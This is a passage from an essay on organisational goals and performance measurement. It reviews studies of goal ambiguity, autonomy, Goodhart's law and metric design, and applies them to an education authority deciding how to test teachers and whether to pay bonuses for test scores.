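| 1 | 50% | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 25% | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| 4 | 6% | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| 8 | 0.4% | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.56 |

In Ethiraj and Levinthal's model, when there are eight goals, staff who pursue one and ignore the other seven do better than staff who reject any change that sets back even one goal. They conclude that managers can help by stating only some of the goals. But staff who can weigh the goals against each other do better still. Ethiraj and Levinthal assume that real managers can't do this, citing research in which people struggled to compare even categories of their own spending, and they acknowledge that much of their result depends on this assumption. So before an authority leaves goals out, it could try telling teachers roughly what each one is worth, as in Courty's model.

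In most organisations, decisions also affect each other. When Ethiraj and Levinthal added 120 links between decisions, the organisation with eight goals still stopped improving. Three alternatives worked better than pursuing all eight at once: giving everyone the same single goal, dividing the goals among departments, and giving everyone one goal at a time in turn. Dividing the goals worked best, because somebody was working on each of them.

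The overall score fell sharply at each switch between goals because staff undid some of what they had achieved on the previous one. Frequent switching also left too little time to make progress on the next goal. Komatsu, a Japanese maker of earth-moving equipment, stayed with each goal for years. It concentrated on quality in the early 1960s, on costs from 1965 to 1970, and then on expanding abroad.

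These results seem to conflict with the worry that people neglect whatever a principal leaves out, but goals interact differently in the simulation than in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model. In the simulation, a change made for one goal is as likely to help another as to hurt it, so an ignored goal doesn't suffer on average. Their teacher has limited energy, so teaching more arithmetic means teaching less reasoning. When Ethiraj and Levinthal looked at cases where the goals conflicted, they also found that pursuing a single goal damaged the others, and that pursuing the goals in turn worked better.

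The authority can therefore leave out a goal such as tidy exercise books, which probably needs no special attention, but not reasoning, which competes with arithmetic for the same five hours. It can also choose more than one goal. Simulated staff who considered two, three or four of the eight goals did slightly worse than those who considered one, but the difference was not statistically significant.

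### Clear goals in government

Scholars have long claimed that public agencies have vaguer goals than companies, but surveys of managers mostly failed to confirm it. In two 2005 articles, Young Han Chun and Hal Rainey tried to measure goal ambiguity more objectively in 115 US federal agencies. They distinguished four kinds: how hard an agency's mission is to understand, how much room for interpretation it leaves when staff turn it into action, how subjective evaluations of progress are, and how unclear the priorities are. According to Jung's *Goals, Ambiguity, and Performance in U.S. Federal Programs and Agencies* (2009), the four were related in different ways to how well staff thought their agencies performed.

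Jung then studied 767 federal programmes that the White House budget office had graded with a questionnaire called the Program Assessment Rating Tool. Jung measured ambiguity partly by the share of a programme's goals that had no concrete target. For example, the Delta Regional Authority aimed to deal with grant applications in 30 days, while a programme that supported Howard University listed student numbers as a goal without saying how many it wanted. Jung also looked at whether programmes gave a clear timescale for each goal, and whether their indicators measured results or only activity.

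Programmes with vaguer goals in 2006 had lower grades in 2007, and the link was strongest for goals that lacked targets. Programmes whose share of goals without a target was 33 percentage points higher had overall grades about 0.3 standard deviations lower, after allowing for size, budget growth and agency.

Clear goals may have improved these programmes, but the questionnaire alone could have produced much of the correlation. It includes questions about whether a programme has specific measures and ambitious targets, and a programme without targets can't show that it met them. Some work is also easier to describe precisely. Jung replies that clear targets make failures easier to see too, which should lower some grades. That is a fair point, but well-run programmes might still both write clearer targets and do better work. Jung also found that agencies with clearer goals reached more of their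 own targets, though an agency can reach more targets by choosing easy ones.

In *Management of Bureaucrats and Public Service Delivery* (2018), Imran Rasul and Daniel Rogger combined independent engineers' assessments of about 4,700 public projects in Nigeria with a survey of how the responsible organisations were managed. Completion rates were about 18 percent higher where staff had one standard deviation more autonomy, and about 14 percent lower where managers relied one standard deviation more on incentives and monitoring.

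Rasul, Rogger and Martin Williams found a similar pattern in *Management, Organizational Performance, and Task Clarity* (2021), which covered more than 3,600 tasks in 45 Ghanaian civil service organisations. Incentives and monitoring had a less negative relationship with task completion when staff could define the task clearly in advance. This fits the idea that close supervision works badly when a supervisor doesn't know beforehand what to check.

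Nobody assigned autonomy at random in either country. Managers may watch staff more closely because projects are already failing, and give more freedom to staff who have earned it. Vague projects may attract the most scrutiny once they go wrong, which could also explain the Ghanaian result.

Even if autonomy helps, these studies are compatible with Jung's, because a ministry can set a clear target for a new clinic and still let the local engineer decide how to build it.

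Anderson's experiment on goal clarity avoided the problem of cause and effect, because chance decided which goal each student had. The students had ten minutes to copy information from handwritten forms into a computer, and each form had ten fields. To make the task seem critical, Anderson told half the students with each goal that the work was for a project on relief from natural disasters. The table shows how many fields they filled in on average:

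| Goal | No mention of disasters | Disaster relief |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.9 | 33.8 |
| Do your best | 35.7 | 36.3 |
| Do your best, with a target of four forms | 40.7 | 36.8 |

The target was fairly demanding as well as precise, so this experiment can't separate the two effects either.

The evidence that a critical task harmed the students with a target is weak. In the main test, the interaction between the goal and the mention of disasters was not significant. Anderson reports a significant harmful effect after adding controls such as fluency in English, but that analysis tests each group against the students who had no goal and no mention of disasters, rather than testing the two groups with a target against each other. A direct comparison of those two groups, using the published averages and standard deviations, gives a p-value of about 0.09.

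This was also hardly a test of high stakes. All the students earned $15 regardless of performance, and mentioning disaster relief raised their agreement that the task was critical only from 3.6 to 4.2 on a seven-point scale. A hospital worried about giving surgeons precise targets would learn very little from it.

### Leaving a goal vague on purpose

In *Ambiguity as Strategy in Organizational Communication* (1984), the communication scholar Eric Eisenberg argued that organisations sometimes benefit from unclear language. People who disagree can work together under a goal that they each interpret differently. Suppose half the teachers at a school want children to memorise methods and the other half want children to discover them. Both groups can support "a good education in mathematics". If the education authority rewrites the goal to settle the dispute, it will offend one group and may lose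 its help with things everyone agreed on.

Vague wording can also make change easier, because people can reinterpret a goal without admitting that they have abandoned it. But it protects the goal's author too. A director of education who promised "excellence" can later deny having promised any particular result, which doesn't help parents. Eisenberg's argument is theoretical, so a principal can't use it to estimate how large any of these benefits are.

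David Manheim, who classified the variants of Goodhart's law with Garrabrant, is more worried about vague goals. In Ribbonfarm's *Overpowered Metrics Eat Underspecified Goals* (2016), he accepts that they are sometimes harmless or even useful, but argues that without a clear goal, people drift toward whatever is easy to measure. For example, he had no particular aim on Twitter, so he started to pay attention to the numbers. When he posted a link to his work with a picture of a quotation from it, "engagement" rose. Then he found that people were clicking on the picture instead of the link, so fewer were reading the work.

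One man's experience is weak evidence, but it suggests that Eisenberg's advice is risky when something pushes people toward the same reading of a vague goal instead of letting them settle on their own. If the authority publishes the June averages next to "a good education in mathematics", the average is the one interpretation that every teacher, head and parent can see. A vague goal beside a prominent number may be worse than either a clear goal or no number. An authority that uses a test should spell out what the test leaves out, and one that wants to leave room for disagreement should be wary of publishing a score.

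### Improving a measure, or doing without one

Even with a clearly worded goal, an organisation needs a way to tell whether people are reaching it. Manheim (2023), in *Building less-flawed metrics*, lists ways to make measures harder to exploit and points out that most have drawbacks. Some involve secrecy, randomness or human judgment, which earlier sections covered. The others are more ordinary, and most organisations could try them.

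Whoever sets the goal can use several measures. If a school's score is half reading and half arithmetic, then science, art and physical education count for nothing. Manheim suggests that even a crude extra measure, such as the hours spent on art, would reduce the pressure to drop art. But more measures take more time, and they don't help if people can exploit them all in the same way. Too many measures may also leave staff unable to decide what to do, as in Ethiraj and Levinthal's simulation.

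Adding the measures into a single score makes schools easier to compare but can hide what matters most. Suppose two schools each have 100 children, some of whom started the year behind:

| | School A | School B |
|---|---|---|
| Children who started behind | 80, of whom 50% pass | 20, of whom 40% pass |
| Other children | 20, of whom 90% pass | 80, of whom 80% pass |
| Overall pass rate | 58% | 72% |

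School A does better with both groups, yet its overall rate is 14 points lower because a larger share of its children started behind. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. Reporting each group separately avoids the problem, but parents then have two numbers to interpret, and results for small groups are noisier.

Another option is to look for loopholes before adopting a measure, which Manheim calls pre-gaming. People imagine that the measure has already gone wrong and work out how. If the authority planned to count the hours each teacher spends in the classroom, someone might notice that teachers would spend less time preparing lessons. The obvious fix is to count preparation too, then meetings with colleagues, and so on. Manheim warns that adding activities in this way takes away the teacher's freedom to decide which ones her class needs.

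The people who know the most loopholes may have reasons to keep quiet about them. The authority could ask retired teachers or teachers of other subjects, whose results won't depend on the test, but it will still miss some loopholes.

A principal can also stop rewarding a measure beyond a certain level. The first 60 points of the June average may come from children who have learned to divide, and the last ten from drilling the layout of the paper. A teacher who gains nothing above 60 can go back to teaching reasoning once her class gets there. But a limit doesn't prevent cheating below 60, and people may treat the limit as a target. Manheim describes rules that cap the hours airline crews can work. Airlines now have to record these hours, and they try to keep crews close to the cap, so some crews may be working more than they did before anyone counted their hours.

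Since no measure stays accurate forever, Manheim recommends setting a date to review it and deciding in advance what would trigger an earlier review. A company that rewards sales could watch for a fall in repeat orders, which might mean that salespeople had become too pushy. Reviews take staff time, and changing a measure makes it harder to compare results over time. If the authority changes its test every few years, it can't easily tell whether children calculate better than they did ten years ago.

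Finally, a principal can decide not to measure something, or to measure it without rewarding it. A school could use test results to pair a teacher whose class is struggling with one whose class is doing well. Manheim considers autonomy incompatible with extensive measurement. He cites research by Rasul and colleagues as showing that autonomy works better in the civil service, but their correlations don't establish that it does. A principal that measures nothing may take years to notice a problem, and may not be able to convince anyone else that it exists. Improvements are hard to show too. Without data on waiting times, it would have been hard to show that England's emergency departments had become faster.

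The right measure also depends on what the principal wants to use it for. Behn, who listed eight uses for performance measures, considers what a city should do if its fire department misses its response-time targets. It could cut the department's budget as a punishment, raise it because the department needs more engines, or replace the fire chief. The city can't choose among these from response times alone. It needs to know why the engines were late, which requires different figures, perhaps on traffic, staffing or the location of fire stations.

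Behn suggests that managers should choose the purpose first and the measure second, but a measure's purpose can change. Manheim gives the example of a phonics check for six-year-olds in England. Its designers meant it to find children who might struggle with reading, but it soon became a way to judge teachers and schools.

### A choice for the school

The education authority has to make these choices for its two hundred schools without knowing everything the models require.

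It should tell teachers the two goals from the first section (working with fractions and explaining why a method works) and roughly how much each is worth, for example that the second is worth twice as much as the first. It should not tell them how to teach either one, and it should ask any teacher who thinks the plan is wrong to say so.

The authority should keep the June test but give each teacher her results topic by topic, since she can't see from an average of 64 that her class can add fractions but not divide them. Staff from another school should mark the papers. Weisbrod (2025), in *Why Strong Rewards in Government and Nonprofit Programs Don't Work*, warns against letting organisations report their own results when money depends on them. Illinois, he writes, based nonprofit hospitals' property tax exemptions on how much charity care they reported, and gave them considerable freedom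 in how to calculate it. Outside markers remove the simplest way to cheat, though they can't tell whether a teacher helped during the test.

To measure reasoning, assessors could visit each school and ask five children, chosen at random that morning, to explain how they would solve a new problem. Suppose 40 percent of the 1,000 children can do it. The margin of error for the whole authority would be about 3 percentage points, or somewhat more because children at the same school tend to resemble each other. That is precise enough to detect a fall to 30 percent while the June averages rose.

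With only five children interviewed at each school, the margin of error for a single school would be more than 40 points. This makes the interviews useless for judging a teacher, which is partly an advantage. The phonics check became a way to judge schools because every child took it, but a ranking of schools based on these interviews would mostly reflect chance.

The authority should pay nothing for points on the June test, at least to begin with. The best bonus is zero if reasoning is worth twice as much as arithmetic and the two compete for the teacher's energy as in the earlier example. Weisbrod similarly thinks it is a mistake for public services in general to reward whatever is easy to measure and disregard the rest. He points to American federal judges, whose salaries have never depended on how well they judge. That example is not clear-cut, because fixed salaries also protect judges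 from politicians who dislike their rulings.

Without a bonus, a teacher may stop trying. Head teachers who often watch lessons could instead give modest raises from a fixed pool. If a class's average test score stays below 50 for two years, the authority could send an experienced teacher to help. Teachers may not welcome the visit, so the test would still put some pressure on them, but much less than a large bonus would.

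Everyone should know the goals, the syllabus and what the authority will do with the results. Until the day of the assessment, the authority should withhold the June questions and the names of the children the assessors will interview. It should publish the combined results for all its schools and tell parents whether their school reached a minimum standard, but it should not publish a ranking. A ranking would give schools a stronger reason to game the test, and it would make School A look worse than School B. Without one, parents would have less power to demand improvement, and they might reasonably object that the figures belong to them.

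Each of these choices could turn out to be wrong. The table lists some discoveries that should change the authority's mind:

| If the authority finds that... | ...it should |
|---|---|
| Schools are cutting science to make room for mathematics | Add a goal for science, and perhaps drop a less important one |
| One way of teaching fractions works best in almost every class | Ask teachers to use it, with room for exceptions |
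| Teachers can't agree on what counts as a good explanation | Publish examples of good and bad ones before measuring any more |
| Assessors often disagree about the same child | Train them, or use fewer and better problems |
| Better arithmetic makes reasoning easier to teach | Pay a bonus for the June average |
| Heads give most of the raises to their friends | Pay everyone on the same scale |
| Weak schools stay weak for years and nobody acts | Publish each school's results, and expect more gaming |
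| Teachers can predict the June questions from old papers | Change the format of the test |

The authority could test the bonus directly by offering one for the June average at a hundred randomly chosen schools and comparing interviews there with those at the other hundred. With 500 children in each group, it would probably detect a fall in reasoning of nine percentage points, but it could easily miss a fall of three. Interviewing 20 children at each school instead of five would roughly halve these figures, at four times the cost.

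The trial should run for at least two or three years, because teachers need time to learn how to raise the score without teaching more mathematics. A bonus that did no harm in the trial might still do harm later, so the authority should continue the interviews after it decides on the bonus.
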